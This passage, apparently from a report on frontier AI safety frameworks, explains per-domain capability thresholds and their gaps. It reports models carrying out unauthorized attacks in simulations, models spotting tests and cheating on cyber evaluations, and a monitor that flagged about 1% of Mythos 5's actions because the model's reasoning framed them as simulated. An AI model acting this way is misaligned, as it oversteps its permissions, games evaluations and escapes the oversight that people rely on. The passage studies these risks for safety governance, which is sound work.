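The rates in the first column are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right whenever they concluded that they were in a simulation. The newest two did much better than Mythos 5, but newer models aren't always safer. In September 2026, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

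### Thresholds for separate abilities

Many developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Morris and colleagues note that companies use these frameworks to check for spikes in ability in particular areas, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches the threshold in one area, the company is supposed to add protections, even if the model still fails ordinary tasks.

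A rule based on average ability would react much more slowly than a threshold for each area. Suppose a model scores 40 in each of ten areas, and its successor scores 95 in cybersecurity and 40 in everything else. The average rises only from 40 to 45.5, but the successor crosses a cybersecurity threshold of 80. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend setting such thresholds before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want people to be able to take over or shut down the system.

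### What the thresholds miss

Thresholds cover only the abilities that someone has thought to test. Separate thresholds can also miss a plan that needs several moderate abilities at once, which is a good reason to track a model's weakest abilities as well. Test results have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

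The harness can also determine whether a model passes a threshold. UK AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the model's harness. The institute later found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A model just below a threshold at release could therefore pass it months later, after outsiders build better tools for it. Testing the model with the best available harness and ample computing power would reduce this risk but can't account for every later improvement.

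Thresholds for ability also don't cover how a model behaves. Anthropic tested its models before release, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within its limits. Monitoring may not catch such behavior either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

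All of these incidents happened during tests for dangerous abilities, with some safeguards turned off so that testers could see what the models could do. Testers therefore need secure containment before they know whether a model has reached a threshold. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.
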